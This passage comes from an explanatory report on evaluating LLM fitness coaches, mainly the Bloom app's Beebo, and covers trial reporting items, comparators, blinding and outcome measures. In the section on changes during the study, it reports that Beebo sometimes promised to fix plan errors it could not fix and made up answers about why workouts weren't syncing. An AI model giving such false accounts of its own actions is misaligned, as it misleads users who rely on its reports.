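The interviews were closer to the study's main purpose and produced clearer results. People in both groups mostly credited their weekly plans, the notifications and a garden pictured on their phone that grew as they completed activities. Those who had Beebo rarely named it as the most useful feature, but they liked being able to ask it to move a session or suggest an alternative. In a chat with Beebo, one participant settled on walking around a shopping mall when it rained. Another complained that Beebo was "talking me out of doing the work" by offering to make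 the plan easier.

The control group was useful here too. Without it, the researchers might have credited the LLM with a sense of accountability that people also got from a plan and a picture of a garden. The complaint about easier plans is valuable because it identifies something the developers can fix, but it came from one person, so it does not show how common the problem is.

### Similar studies

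Few researchers have followed people using an LLM coach in their daily lives. Jörke and colleagues cite three earlier studies, which they call preliminary. One was a study of how people used WHOOP Coach. In another, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied a chatbot for New Year's resolutions that adapted its suggestions to details such as the user's location and the time.

The third is HealthGuru, a sleep chatbot. Wang, Griffith and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Personalized Health Support through Data-Driven, Theory-Guided LLMs*, tested it with 16 people who wore a ring that tracked their sleep. It makes a useful comparison with the two Stanford studies:

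| Study | People | Duration | Comparator | Behavioural outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTCoach | 16 | One session | None | Not measured |
| Bloom | 54 | Four weeks | The app without LLM features | Activity rose in both groups, with no demonstrated difference |
| HealthGuru | 16 | Eight weeks, including 20 days with each chatbot | A plainer LLM chatbot | People slept 22 minutes longer per night with HealthGuru |

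HealthGuru recommends activities based on the weather, the time of day and how well the person slept after similar activities in the past. The plainer chatbot could answer questions about people's sleep data but didn't make such recommendations. Everyone used both, in an order that varied from person to person. With 16 people, this design gives a more precise comparison than two groups of eight would, because it compares each person with themselves, so it doesn't matter if some naturally sleep longer than others. But habits people pick up from the first chatbot may carry over into their time with the second.

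People slept an average of 6.84 hours with HealthGuru and 6.48 hours with the plainer chatbot. Wang and colleagues overstated their results when they concluded that HealthGuru "substantially outperformed" the other chatbot in promoting healthier sleep. Of the eight measures they compared from the ring, only sleep duration and an activity score differed significantly. There was no significant difference in the overall sleep score or in sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed spent asleep. People also didn't report making more changes to their routine with HealthGuru.

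If the two chatbots were equally good, testing eight unrelated measures at the usual threshold of 0.05 would give about a 34% chance of at least one false positive. A simple but rather strict correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.006. Neither of the two significant results would pass, because both had a p-value of 0.027, meaning that a difference at least that large would turn up 2.7% of the time if the chatbots were equally good. The two results also have the same test statistic, which may be a copying error, since an exact match between two different measures would be a surprising coincidence.

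Although HealthGuru may well help people sleep, its study had fewer than a third as many participants as Bloom's, and the paper made a much bolder claim about behaviour.

Another approach is to test one part of coaching at a time. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes a randomised trial of five chatbots that help people set goals. The simplest asks two fixed questions, and another guides people through the process with a script. Two more add either suggestions or personalised feedback from an LLM to that guidance, and the last combines all of these features. Comparing the chatbots can show which features help people set specific goals and make workable plans. However, people may not follow their plans, so better goals alone would not show that a chatbot had changed behaviour.

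## Describing the coach that was tested

Any effect found in a trial is specific to the coach people used and the help that came with it. Authors describe that coach in the 12 subitems of CONSORT-EHEALTH item 5, and report how it changed during the study under 3b-i. These subitems were written when people wrote a health app's content in advance. An LLM coach generates its replies during the conversation, so several of the subitems need to be reinterpreted.

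### The model and its instructions

Under item 5-iii, authors give the date or version of the product and of any comparator. They state whether they froze the product during the study, and they describe "dynamic components such as news feeds" that could make the study hard to repeat. For an LLM coach, these components include nearly everything the user reads.

The app's version number covers little of what determines the coach's replies. They depend on the model, the prompts (the developers' written instructions to the model) and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Changing any of these changes the coach, even if the app looks the same on the phone.

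Jörke and colleagues give the dated name of Bloom's model, gpt-4o-2024-11-20. If Pacer's developers request their model by a name without a date, the provider could replace it in the sixth week of a 12-week trial without telling them. The comparison would still be fair, because people were randomly assigned to Pacer. But the result would combine the effects of two coaches, and if people walked less from the seventh week, the researchers might attribute the drop to boredom.

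Another team could not reproduce a conversation word for word, even with a complete record. The Bloom researchers ran their safety tests at temperature 0, which minimises randomness, and the scores still varied slightly over ten runs. A realistic aim is to reproduce the kind of replies people got.

Freezing the coach completely during a trial can be a bad idea if it starts giving dangerous advice. A sensible compromise is to keep the model and prompts fixed except for urgent safety changes, and to report each change.

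### Checks on what the coach tells people

Subitem 5-iv covers how developers made sure their information was accurate and of good quality. Nobody can check all of an LLM's replies beforehand, so developers test a sample and add filters that check each new reply.

For Bloom, the researchers interviewed four experts, including a former health coach, and drew up five categories of harm: injury or overexertion, body image and eating disorders, mental health, motivation through guilt, and inaccurate advice. Each category has a filter, which is an LLM given instructions and examples. If any filter flags a message from Beebo, an LLM rewrites it before the user sees it.

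The team also published a dataset of 600 examples, each with a user's message, a reply and a label of safe or harmful. They put 100 of these in the filters' instructions and used 400 to tune the filters. The last 100 came from ten outside researchers and are the fairest test, because the team had not tuned the filters on them:

| Result on the 100 outside examples | Original labels | Corrected labels |
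|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages that the filters caught | 96% | 97% |
| Flagged messages that were really harmful | 78% | 90% |
| All messages classified correctly | 85% | 92% |

Jörke and colleagues added the corrected column because they decided afterwards that seven of the harmful examples had been labelled "safe". They may well be right, but they were evaluating their own filters, so it is good that they published both sets of figures.

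The corrected figures imply that the filters wrongly flagged about six of the 43 safe messages. Such errors matter more in real use than in the test, where about half the messages were harmful. If one in 100 of Beebo's messages were harmful, the filters would catch nearly all of the 10 harmful messages in every 1,000 but also flag about 140 safe ones. The true number is probably lower, since the test included difficult borderline cases. Still, one participant complained that any mention of feeling unwell brought advice to see a doctor. The filters are part of the coach that people experienced, and Beebo's caution would be hard to explain if a report left them out.

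The rewriting also did well, with only 0.18% of the harmful messages in the corrected set still counting as harmful afterwards. However, the same filters made that judgement, so a bad rewrite that fooled them would have counted as a success. Human raters would have provided a stronger test. The researchers themselves describe their results as evidence that the filters reduce risk, not that they eliminate it. (Whether anyone came to harm during the study is a separate matter, covered later.)

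### Code, prompts and transcripts

Subitems 5-v and 5-vi cover replication and preservation. Authors should publish the code, screenshots or flowcharts, and archive the product, because it is likely to change or disappear. Bloom does very well on these subitems because its code, prompts and safety dataset are public.

But the code sends each message to a model on OpenAI's servers. Once OpenAI withdraws that model, the code can only run with a different one. Another team could then rebuild the app, with its garden and its weekly plans, but Beebo would be slightly different from the version the 54 participants could have used in 2025.

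Researchers can avoid this problem by using an open-weight model, which they can download and keep, but few have done so. Huo, Boyle and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, reviewed 137 studies that tested chatbots' health advice, and 136 of them used closed models.

If the model must be closed, a record of how it behaved is the next best option. Transcripts are ideal, but they contain details of people's health, so publishing them requires consent and careful editing. Researchers could also save the coach's replies to a fixed set of invented conversations, like the 160 unfinished ones from the GPTCoach study. A later team could then give the same conversations to a new model and compare the replies.

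### Features, theory and dose

Under item 5-viii, authors describe the product's features, the theory behind them and how the product adapts to each person. The Bloom paper does this with a standard list of 93 behaviour change techniques. It assigns nine to the chat, including problem solving and reminding people of past successes, and assigns others to the plans, the garden and the notifications. Readers can then see which techniques the control group got without an LLM.

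For a chatbot, though, such a list only records what the developers intended. They can prompt the model to use a technique, but researchers need transcripts to check whether it did.

The description should also cover the coach's memory, because a coach that keeps a record of a user's bad knee is a different product from one that the user has to remind every week. Bloom's software, for example, writes a summary after each conversation for the model to use in the next one.

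Item 5-viii mentions the average amount of text on a page, which is relevant here. In early experiments, Beebo seemed less empathetic and supportive when its replies were shorter, so the developers let it write longer ones. Its wordiness then became a common complaint. Reply length could affect whether people keep using a coach, and it might differ considerably between two studies that use the same model.

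Subitem 5-ix covers the intended dose. For Bloom, this was an opening conversation and weekly check-ins, with extra chats whenever people wanted them. Figures on actual use are hard to interpret without the intended dose, because one chat a week is full use of a coach designed for weekly check-ins but low use of one designed for daily conversations.

### The people around the app

The last three subitems cover human involvement (5-x), reminders (5-xi), and any training or support alongside the product (5-xii). For each, authors may need to separate what the study provided from what ordinary users would get.

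Bloom's participants got a lot of attention from the researchers. Each began with an hour on Zoom with a researcher, who helped them install the app, listened to them think aloud as they set it up, and interviewed them. A week later, they had a 10-minute call to check that they were following the study's procedures and to solve technical problems. They filled in weekly surveys and optional daily ones about their activity and mood. The researchers monitored survey responses and app use throughout, and interviewed participants for an hour at the end.

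The app also sent notifications every morning, every evening and 15 minutes after each planned activity. Both groups had the same schedule, but an LLM wrote the messages for one group and the other group's came from templates. The description should therefore also include the instructions for writing notifications. Bloom's instructions included the last ten notifications to encourage variety, but some people still found the messages repetitive.

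Much of this contact could have made people more active. Telling a researcher about an exercise goal is a small commitment, and a daily question about exercise is a reminder to exercise. The final interview came too late to change their behaviour directly, but knowing that somebody would ask how it had gone could have motivated them.

Both groups had the same contact with researchers, so that contact can't by itself explain a difference between them, but it might affect how much the LLM adds. If calls from a researcher already make people feel accountable, Beebo can add less, and the study would understate its value to someone at home alone. But the hour of help may also have kept people using Beebo who would otherwise have given up on the first evening, in which case the study would overstate its value.

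The study therefore tested Bloom together with the surveys and about 70 minutes of live contact before and during the four weeks. Someone who downloads the app from GitHub gets much less.

### Changes during the study

Subitem 3b-i covers major bug fixes, downtime, changes to content, and other unexpected events such as staff changes. For an LLM coach, editing even one sentence of the prompt counts as a change to content.

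Before the main study, Bloom's developers revised the app substantially after a two-month pilot with 16 people, who were the developers themselves, colleagues and friends. This kind of history belongs under item 5-ii. During the main study, they used monitoring software to find and fix further bugs. The main paper mentions these fixes in one sentence, without listing or dating them.

The dates would be useful because participants started in four batches, a week apart. A bug fixed at the end of the third week would have affected the first batch for three weeks and the last batch not at all. It would also help to know which version of the app each bug affected. A bug in both versions might make everyone a little less active, but a bug in the chat alone could hide a benefit of the LLM.

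Some faults were specific to the LLM. Beebo sometimes made errors when it changed a plan, then promised to fix them later, which it could not do. When people asked why their workouts weren't syncing, it sometimes made up an answer. The safety tests checked only the text of single replies, so they could not have revealed a failed change to a plan.

### How completely studies describe their coaches

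Most studies of LLM health chatbots leave out something important. Zhao and colleagues checked how fully their 38 studies reported seven features:

| Feature | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | 33 | 5 | 0 |
| Role or persona | 33 | 1 | 4 |
| Example conversations | 32 | 0 | 6 |
| How it adapts to the person | 27 | 3 | 8 |
| Conversation history and memory | 21 | 0 | 17 |
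| Safety measures | 16 | 7 | 15 |
| Prompts | 13 | 18 | 7 |

Leaving out a coach's prompt has been compared to reporting a drug trial without disclosing the active compound. The comparison is fair because the GPTCoach study found that prompts can turn a chatbot that lectures into one that mostly asks questions.

The top row probably overstates how well the studies reported the model's version. Zhao and colleagues' own summary of the studies has entries such as "GPT-4" and "GPT family" but no dated versions. Huo and colleagues found much poorer reporting. Of their 137 studies, only one fully described the model's version, none gave a comprehensive account of settings such as temperature, and 36 described none of the model's characteristics. Their search ended in October 2023, so reporting may have improved since, but much of the gap between the two reviews may come from what each counted as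 a version.

Reviews of related fields have found similar gaps. *Large Language Model–Based Agents for Physical Activity and Cognitive Training* (Silacci, Giachetti and colleagues, 2026) covers ten studies. Prompts were central to their design but inconsistently documented. *Conversational Agents to Support Pain Management*, which is not limited to LLMs, reports that the reviewers sometimes had to consult outside sources to find out what technology a chatbot used.

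Two of the newer guidelines cover points that item 5 does not. Under CONSORT-AI, authors should explain where the system's input data came from and how it handled poor or missing data. For a coach, those data come from a watch. If Maria leaves hers on the charger for three days, Pacer might ignore the gap, ask her about it, or mistake it for three days of inactivity and console her.

Under CHART, the guideline for studies of chatbots' health advice, researchers also record exactly what they used and when. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a study of advice on vegetarian and vegan diets, followed CHART and reported the model identifiers, how the models were accessed and the dates of the questions. It also treated each chatbot as a product with particular settings, not just as the underlying model. The same approach suits a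 health coach, where the product also includes plans, reminders and filters.

### Whether a result applies to the next model

The model used in the Bloom paper was more than a year old when the paper appeared at a conference in 2026. Companies replace their models faster than researchers can run and publish trials, so readers will nearly always want to know about a newer coach than the one in the study.

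One view is that the effects come mainly from the coaching method. Bloom's opening conversation follows Active Choices, which researchers had already validated with human coaches, and a plan for Monday morning may help no matter who suggests it. Bloom also reused GPTCoach's chains of prompts with a newer model, GPT-4o instead of GPT-4, and people's first impressions were again very good. They rated the app 4.4 out of 5 on average. This is weak evidence because the control group, whose version had no chatbot, rated it 4.1.

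The other view is that the method is only a set of instructions, and models differ in how well they follow them. A newer model might make fewer mistakes with plans and check people's watch data more often, which neither GPTCoach nor Beebo did much unprompted. Jörke and colleagues expect improvements like these to increase the coach's effect. But a newer model could do worse with old prompts. Instructions written to stop GPT-4 from lecturing people might make a more reserved model withhold advice when someone wants it.

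Both views are partly right, and researchers can test some of this without a new trial. Makers of generic drugs usually don't repeat the original trials. They show that their version delivers the same substance into the blood at much the same rate. Pacer's developers could likewise use saved conversations to check whether a new model follows the method, retains what people tell it and passes the safety tests. If it behaves much like the old model, researchers can reasonably expect a similar effect.

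The comparison with drugs is limited because nobody has shown which features of a conversation make people exercise more. Two models could score the same for motivational interviewing and still differ in something that matters, such as how often they suggest an easier plan. A close match is therefore a reason to expect a similar effect on behaviour, but it doesn't measure that effect. If the new model behaves very differently, the old result, good or bad, provides little evidence about it.

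## What the coach is compared with

People who used the full Bloom app, with its LLM, walked 994 more steps a day during the study than in the three months before it, a statistically significant increase. The control group, whose app had no LLM, walked 1,648 more. The share of people who got the recommended 150 minutes of activity a week rose from 31% to 74% in the LLM group and from 41% to 71% in the control group. Without a control group, the LLM group's results would have looked like a clear success.

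### Why a gain is not an effect

Something other than the LLM must have made the control group more active. The plain app, with its weekly plans and garden, may have caused part of the increase. The rest could have happened without any app.

One possible cause is regression to the mean. Steps vary from week to week, and people who have just had an unusually low week tend to return towards their normal level. Suppose adults in a town average 7,000 steps a day, the spread of steps stays the same, and the correlation between one week's steps and a later week's is 0.7. People who walk 5,000 steps a day in the first week will later average about 7,000 + 0.7 × (5,000 − 7,000) = 5,600. Researchers who recruited those people for Pacer would see a gain of 600 steps a day even if nobody opened the app.

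*Using mHealth Technology in a Self-Management Intervention to Promote Physical Activity* notes that a review by Waters and colleagues linked screening out active people to meaningful improvements in control groups. Bloom's researchers also screened out highly active people, using a questionnaire about the previous seven days. Because they measured baseline steps over three months, one slow week would have made little difference to the baseline, but a few slow months, perhaps because of an injury, could still have lowered it.

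The season probably raised step counts too. The study ran in May and June, so the baseline covered late winter and spring. *Seasonal, Monthly, and Holiday Patterns in Self-Monitored Step Counts* reports two years of step counts from 120 Swedish adults with type 2 diabetes or prediabetes. They averaged 7,098 steps a day in winter, 7,805 in spring and 7,993 in May, the highest month. If Bloom's participants followed the same pattern, the season would have added very roughly 300 to 500 steps a day.

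The American figure may be different, but steps vary with the seasons in the United States too. *The All of Us Research Program’s wearables dataset* shows a seasonal pattern among 53,295 people with Fitbits. An earlier study of 25 people in South Carolina and Tennessee, cited in *Walking behaviour and glycemic control in type 2 diabetes*, found that they took 900 more steps a day in summer than in winter.

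Taking part in a study can also change behaviour. *Weight change in control group participants in behavioural weight loss interventions* suggests that control groups may improve because of the baseline assessment or because people know they are in a trial. Bloom's participants had already worn their watches for months, but the regular questions about exercise were new. The payments did not depend on steps, so they probably did more to keep people in the study than to get them walking.

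Motivation at sign-up may have mattered more. According to a standard questionnaire, 30 of the 54 participants were preparing to become more active and nine had already started. Many of them might have walked more that spring anyway.

Gains like these are common in control groups. *Physical activity monitors to enhance amount of physical activity in older adults* reports that Waters and colleagues found similar changes in both groups in eight of 29 exercise trials. Some of the gains may be exaggerated because much of the evidence is self-reported, as *Control group changes in objectively measured physical activity in primary care* points out, but Bloom's figures came from watches.

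Other control groups barely change. In *The effect of a pedometer-based community walking intervention*, a 12-week trial, daily steps rose from 6,802 to 9,977 in the walking group and from 6,924 to 7,078 in the control group. The walking group's gain of 3,175 steps was close to the intervention's estimated effect of 3,022. Without a control group, nobody could have known that this gain was mostly due to the intervention and that Bloom's was not.

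### What each comparator tests

Bloom had no group without an app, so its results cannot show how much of the control group's gain came from the plain app and how much from the season or anything else. A different comparator would have answered a different question, as these possible trials of Pacer illustrate:

| What the control group gets | Question the trial answers |
|---|---|
| A place on a waiting list | Is getting Pacer now better than waiting for it? |
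| Usual care | Does Pacer improve on the care people already get? |
| An attention control, which takes up similar time but leaves out the coaching | Does Pacer do more than attention and a new app would? |
| Pacer without the LLM | Does the LLM make the app more effective? |
| A rule-based chatbot | Do generated replies work better than replies written in advance? |
| A general-purpose chatbot | Is Pacer better than a chatbot people could use anyway? |
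| A human coach | Could Pacer replace the human coach? |

A waiting-list control group is cheap, and everyone eventually gets the product. However, people who expect to receive Pacer in April may put off exercising until then, which would make Pacer look more effective than it is. Others may be disappointed and download a rival app, which would make Pacer look less effective.

Studies of mental health apps still very often use weak comparators. *Public availability of evidence-based mental health apps*, a 2026 review, found that 58% of studies used only passive controls, such as a waiting list or no treatment, and 35% used active controls. An earlier review, *Methodological Challenges in Randomized Controlled Trials on Smartphone-Based Treatment in Psychiatry*, found 11 trials with a waiting list and only four that attempted any kind of placebo, such as an inactive version of the app.

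When a control group receives "usual care", readers need to know what that included, because it can mean regular appointments with a nurse or almost nothing. The 2026 review counted it as an active control, while Goldberg, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Mobile phone-based interventions for mental health*, counted it as inactive if the app group received it too. Under CONSORT-EHEALTH subitem 5-viii, authors describe the comparator's features as well as the product's.

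An attention control is hard to design because it may itself act as a treatment. *A New Mental Health Mobile App for Well-Being and Stress Reduction* used a control app with the same menu, tutorial and notifications as the real one. People in the control group spent 20 minutes observing how they felt instead of doing the well-being activities. The researchers acknowledged that this involved a kind of mindfulness training, so their control may have been a mild treatment. A control app for Pacer would have a similar problem if it asked people about their exercise every day.

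General-purpose chatbots complicate all the other comparisons. A participant randomly assigned to a step counter can still ask a chatbot for a walking plan. If many participants do, the trial partly compares one chatbot with another, and Pacer's effect will look smaller than it would against a step counter alone. Researchers can't easily prevent this, but they can ask both groups what else they used.

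A general-purpose chatbot is also a good comparator, because a specialised coach has to offer something more to be worth paying for. The GPTCoach researchers compared single messages and found that GPTCoach asked far more questions than GPT-4 with basic instructions. A trial would have to show that asking more questions makes people more active over weeks or months.

The best comparator is usually whatever people would otherwise get. A clinic with no exercise programme might reasonably compare Pacer with usual care, while a company deciding whether to pay for an LLM needs to compare the app with and without it. Under subitem 2a-ii, authors briefly justify their choice of comparator, and for a coach they should name the decision that the trial is meant to inform.

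### Effects shrink against stronger comparators

Goldberg and colleagues brought together 14 meta-analyses of phone-based mental health programmes, covering 145 randomised trials and 47,940 people. They used standardised effects (d), which divide the difference between two group means by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. An effect of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation. These are their figures for smartphone programmes:

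| Outcome | Against no active control | Against active controls of any kind | Against another treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.47 | 0.09 | – |
| Anxiety | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Depression | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Quality of life | 0.35 | – | 0.02 |

None of the effects in the last column is statistically significant, nor is the 0.09 for stress. The figures come from different sets of trials, so the comparator may not be the only reason for the decline. Some of the sets are small, and the pattern has exceptions. Meditation apps, for example, did nearly as well on depression against other treatments (0.28) as against inactive controls (0.35).

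Stopping smoking is a closer parallel to coaching because it is a behaviour. Text message programmes had an effect of 0.31 against controls with no intended therapeutic content, some of them inactive, and 0.19 against active controls. Both estimates are based on more than 14,000 people, so the programmes very probably help, though by less than a trial with a weak comparator would suggest.

The evidence on walking is more limited but suggests the same. *Effectiveness of pedometer-based walking programmes in improving some modifiable risk factors* groups trials with older adults by comparator. Activity improved in all three trials in which the control group had no contact with researchers, but in neither of the two with an active control. Five trials are too few to establish much, but *Physical activity monitors to enhance amount of physical activity in older adults* also reports larger effects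 against inactive controls.

An app's measured effect can shrink against a stronger comparator for two reasons. The comparator may provide the same attention and hope as the app, so these no longer add to the difference between the groups. It may also be an effective treatment itself. If Pacer and a good walking group each add 800 steps a day, a trial that compares them will find no difference, although both increase walking. A small effect against another treatment is therefore not evidence that an app is useless.

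### Expectation and blinding

A digital placebo effect is an improvement that comes from people's belief that an app will help rather than from its particular content. In *Current evidence on the efficacy of mental health smartphone apps*, Linardon, Torous and colleagues pooled 176 trials of apps for depression and anxiety. The Mental Elf, a website that summarises mental health research, suggests that a digital placebo effect may explain why the apps did better against inactive controls than against active ones. It may well be part of the explanation, but the real benefits of active comparators may be too.

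Researchers have tried to create such expectations on purpose. In *Induction of Efficacy Expectancies in an Ambulatory Smartphone-Based Digital Placebo*, 132 healthy people used a sham app, supposedly for mood and stress, for 20 days. One group got instructions meant to raise their expectations, another got feedback that the app was working, a third got both, and the rest got neither.

An LLM coach can do both in ordinary use, by introducing itself as a proven programme and then congratulating people on their progress. It's debatable whether this should count as a placebo effect, since encouragement is a real part of coaching. But if any app that congratulated people would help them just as much, they don't need an LLM.

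One solution is a placebo app. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of InsightApp for Anxiety, Valued Action, and Psychological Resilience* describes a trial that replaced the coach with attention and memory tasks and questions about personality. The placebo was meant to ensure that both groups wanted equally to feel better and to please the researchers, and believed equally in the app they were given. This works only if people find the placebo believable, and someone who wanted help with exercise might soon doubt that memory tests would provide it.

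In Bloom's surveys, the control group used an app that had no LLM and did not use their answers to personalise anything. After four weeks, they still gave an average of 4.00 out of 5 for having received personalised advice, compared with 4.23 in the LLM group. They also gave 3.36 for the statement that Beebo cared about their well-being, although they couldn't chat with it. These ratings may reflect participants' politeness or the research team's kindness, as well as expectation. Whatever the reason, they make GPTCoach's 4.6 for personalised advice, which had no comparator, much less impressive.

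Blinding means keeping people from knowing who is in which group. Under subitem 11a-i, authors specify who was blinded and who wasn't. According to JMIR's form, participants in web-based trials usually can't be blinded, but the people who assess outcomes or analyse the data often can. Goldberg and colleagues found that problems with blinding participants and staff were the most common source of a high risk of bias in the trials they covered.

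Researchers can more easily control whether participants know which version is the "intervention of interest", which is the subject of subitem 11a-ii. If an advertisement invites people to try a new AI coach and half of them then get a step counter, those given the step counter will know they have missed out and may try less hard. If the advertisement instead offers one of two walking apps, both groups can believe that theirs is the one that works. Subitem 4a-iii therefore covers what researchers told people during recruitment.

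Jörke and colleagues do not report who was blinded or whether participants knew which version of Bloom was of interest. The researchers who helped people set up the app must have seen which version each person had, and could have been unintentionally more enthusiastic with one group. Nothing suggests this happened, including the LLM group's lower step gain, but a larger trial could use helpers who don't know what the researchers hope to find.

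Blinding is easier when both groups get a chatbot. The two chatbots can have the same name, interface and schedule, and differ only in their instructions or in whether an LLM writes the replies. Participants may still guess which one they have, especially if one is much worse, so researchers should ask them at the end which one they think they had. Item 11b, on how similar the two interventions are, would be very relevant to such a trial, although JMIR's form describes it as usually irrelevant to digital trials.

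### What Bloom's control group can show

Jörke and colleagues chose a demanding control, meant to resemble a strong app from before LLMs. Control participants typed answers to the same reflective questions Beebo asked, saw the same activity guidelines, and made a weekly plan from a menu. They also had the garden, activity tracking and standard notifications. An earlier study cited in the Bloom paper found that answering reflective questions before making a plan led to more steps than an automatically personalised plan did, so the questions may themselves have been an effective treatment.

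The control group did not get the conversations with Beebo, the plans it generated, the written summaries of their progress and data, or the personalised notifications. The study can therefore test these LLM features together, but not the conversations alone. If the LLM group had walked much more than the control group, the notifications might have been responsible. It did not, but a helpful feature and a harmful one might have cancelled each other out.

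Jörke and colleagues describe the control as a way to isolate the effects of adding the LLM, which is fair. In their discussion, they also conclude that Beebo's role as a coach influenced people's attitudes more than personalisation did, and advise designers that personalisation alone may not increase activity much in the short term. But no group in the study got personalisation without the coach. These conclusions come mainly from interviews, in which people often credited Beebo's supportive tone, and people can be wrong about what changed them.

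A factorial trial could separate the features. Chance would decide whether each person got the chat and, separately, whether they got personalised plans and notifications:

| | Standard plans and notifications | Personalised plans and notifications |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | Group A | Group B |
| Chat | Group C | Group D |

Researchers would estimate the average effect of the chat by comparing C and D with A and B, and that of personalisation by comparing B and D with A and C. Both estimates would use every participant. This works well unless the researchers also want to know whether each feature works better in the presence of the other, which takes many more people. In Bloom, the conversations also supplied much of the information for personalising the rest of the app. Group B would have no chat, so an LLM could instead personalise the app using the answers that people typed into the form.

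The most important missing comparator is a rule-based chatbot. Jörke and colleagues left it out because most exercise apps before LLMs had no chatbot, so there was no established design to copy. They also wanted to study LLM features across an app rather than compare two kinds of coach. Both reasons are sensible for a study meant to produce design ideas, and a third group would have left only about 18 people per group.

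The Bloom researchers acknowledge that a chatbot without an LLM might have produced some of the same results, but they give two reasons for doubting that this matters much. First, their findings on attitudes and on people's relationship with Beebo differ from earlier work on rule-based coaches. This is weak evidence, because those studies involved other people and other apps. Second, they think a simpler chatbot was unlikely to have increased activity more than Bloom did. That may be true, but a simpler chatbot that did equally well would be the better choice, because it is cheaper to run and researchers can check every sentence beforehand.

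The Bloom paper notes that meta-analyses have found that older chatbots can increase physical activity, so comparing an LLM coach with one is especially important. The study can't show whether people benefit from an LLM or just from having something to talk to. A claim that LLMs coach better than earlier chatbots would need a trial comparing the two.

### Matching a human coach

When an LLM coach is compared with a human coach, the aim is usually to show that it is about as good. An LLM coach costs much less, so it could be worth using even if it were slightly less effective. Finding no significant difference in a small trial doesn't show that the two are about equally good, because such a trial will often find none even if the human coach is far better.

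A non-inferiority trial avoids this mistake. Before it starts, the researchers choose a margin, which is the largest loss they would accept in return for the lower cost. Let D be the average daily steps with Pacer minus the average with a human coach, and let M be the margin. Pacer is non-inferior if the whole 95% confidence interval for D lies above −M. With a margin of 400 steps, three invented trials might turn out like this:

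| Trial | Estimate of D | 95% interval | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −100 | −1,900 to 1,700 | No | Not shown |
| Large | −100 | −350 to 150 | No | Yes |
| Very large | −200 | −350 to −50 | Yes, Pacer is worse | Yes |

The first two trials have the same estimate, and neither found a significant difference. But the small one does not rule out a loss of 1,900 steps a day with Pacer. The very large trial shows that Pacer is worse than a human coach, though by less than the researchers had agreed to accept.

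The margin has to be smaller than the benefit of human coaching. If a human coach adds 800 steps a day compared with no coach, a margin of 800 would allow a chatbot that adds almost nothing to pass, provided the trial was large enough. A margin of 400 would require the chatbot to keep at least half the benefit. Researchers need good earlier evidence to choose the margin, and they must choose it before they see the results. Otherwise, they could pick one that their chatbot passes.

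If the human coaches were badly trained or most people skipped their calls, Pacer might match them without helping anyone, even with a sensible margin. Low use also makes the two groups more alike, which makes it easier for Pacer to fall within the margin. A third group with no coach would show whether the human coaches made a difference in that trial, and so whether matching them is evidence that Pacer works.

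## What is measured: steps, self-reports and harms

The Bloom study produced four activity measures from participants' watches and more than 40 scores from surveys taken before and after the four weeks. Some results favoured the LLM group, some the control group, and many barely differed between the two. Anyone asking whether the LLM helped has to decide which results matter most, and researchers should ideally decide this before they see the data.

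### Deciding on outcomes in advance

Under item 6a of CONSORT-EHEALTH, authors define their prespecified primary and secondary outcomes, including how and when they measured each one. "Physical activity" is too vague. Pacer's developers might specify average daily steps in weeks 11 and 12, counting only days when the person wore the watch for at least ten hours. Without that definition, they could try several periods and definitions of a valid day, then report the combination that makes Pacer look best. Under item 6b, authors report any changes to the outcomes after the trial began and explain why they made them.

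Other entries in JMIR's form cover what participants report themselves. Under 4b-i, authors state whether participants assessed their own outcomes through online questionnaires. Under 6a-i, they state whether those questionnaires were validated for online use, that is, checked to make sure they measure what they should, and describe the survey's design using CHERRIES, a separate checklist for online surveys. Under 6a-iii, they state whether, how and when they collected qualitative feedback, for example in interviews.

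Jörke and colleagues do much of this for Bloom. They name the source of each questionnaire, print the questions they wrote themselves and state their hypotheses about the watch data. However, they don't say which of steps, distance, energy burned and exercise time is the primary outcome. This is reasonable in an exploratory study, but a trial meant to establish an effect would need to choose one.

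### What a watch records

A watch estimates steps from movement, so it records walking well but swimming and weight training poorly. Its figures for energy burned and exercise time cover more kinds of activity but depend on the manufacturer's formulas.

The difference matters for Bloom because the LLM group made more varied plans, with an average of 3.8 types of activity a week compared with 2.5 in the control group. If Beebo persuaded someone to replace a walk with stretching, their step count would fall even if they exercised for just as long. The gap between the groups does depend heavily on the measure:

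| Measure | Change with the LLM | Change without it |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per day | +994 | +1,648 |
| Distance walked or run per day | +0.52 km | +0.75 km |
| Active energy burned per day | +80 kcal | +88 kcal |
| Exercise time per day | +11.7 minutes | +12.6 minutes |
| Share of people who got 150 minutes of activity a week | 31% to 74% | 41% to 71% |

The LLM group's gain in steps was about 40% smaller than the control group's, but its gain in exercise time was only 7% smaller. None of the differences between the groups in the first four rows was statistically significant, so this pattern may be due to chance, and the varied plans are only a possible explanation for it.

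In the last row, the share of people meeting the guideline rose by 43 percentage points with the LLM and by 30 without it, but the LLM group started lower and the two groups finished only three points apart. The percentages also appear to cover just the 36 people with enough data on exercise time. If so, one person would account for five or six points of a group's percentage, more than the final gap between the groups.

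Any measure with a cut-off can mislead in this way. Someone who goes from 145 to 155 minutes a week counts as a success, while someone who goes from 20 to 140 does not. If several people in one group happen to start just below the cut-off, many of that group can meet the guideline with very little extra exercise. The share of people who meet the guideline is easy to understand and worth reporting, but the average change in minutes uses more of the information.

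### What people say they did

The Bloom study also measured self-reported activity with the short form of the International Physical Activity Questionnaire, which covers vigorous activity, moderate activity, walking and sitting over the previous seven days. It is one of the most widely used physical activity questionnaires, but it is not very accurate.

*Validity of the international physical activity questionnaire short form (IPAQ-SF)* (Lee, Macfarlane and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 23 studies that compared the questionnaire with devices or fitness tests. Its correlation with devices ranged from 0.09 to 0.39, where 1 would mean that both ranked people in exactly the same order. No correlation reached 0.50, the minimum the reviewers considered acceptable. In the six studies that compared amounts of activity, people over-reported by 84% on average, although in one they under-reported by 28%.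 A later study of Chilean adults, *Validity and reliability of the international physical activity questionnaire short form*, found a similarly weak correlation of 0.26 for total activity.

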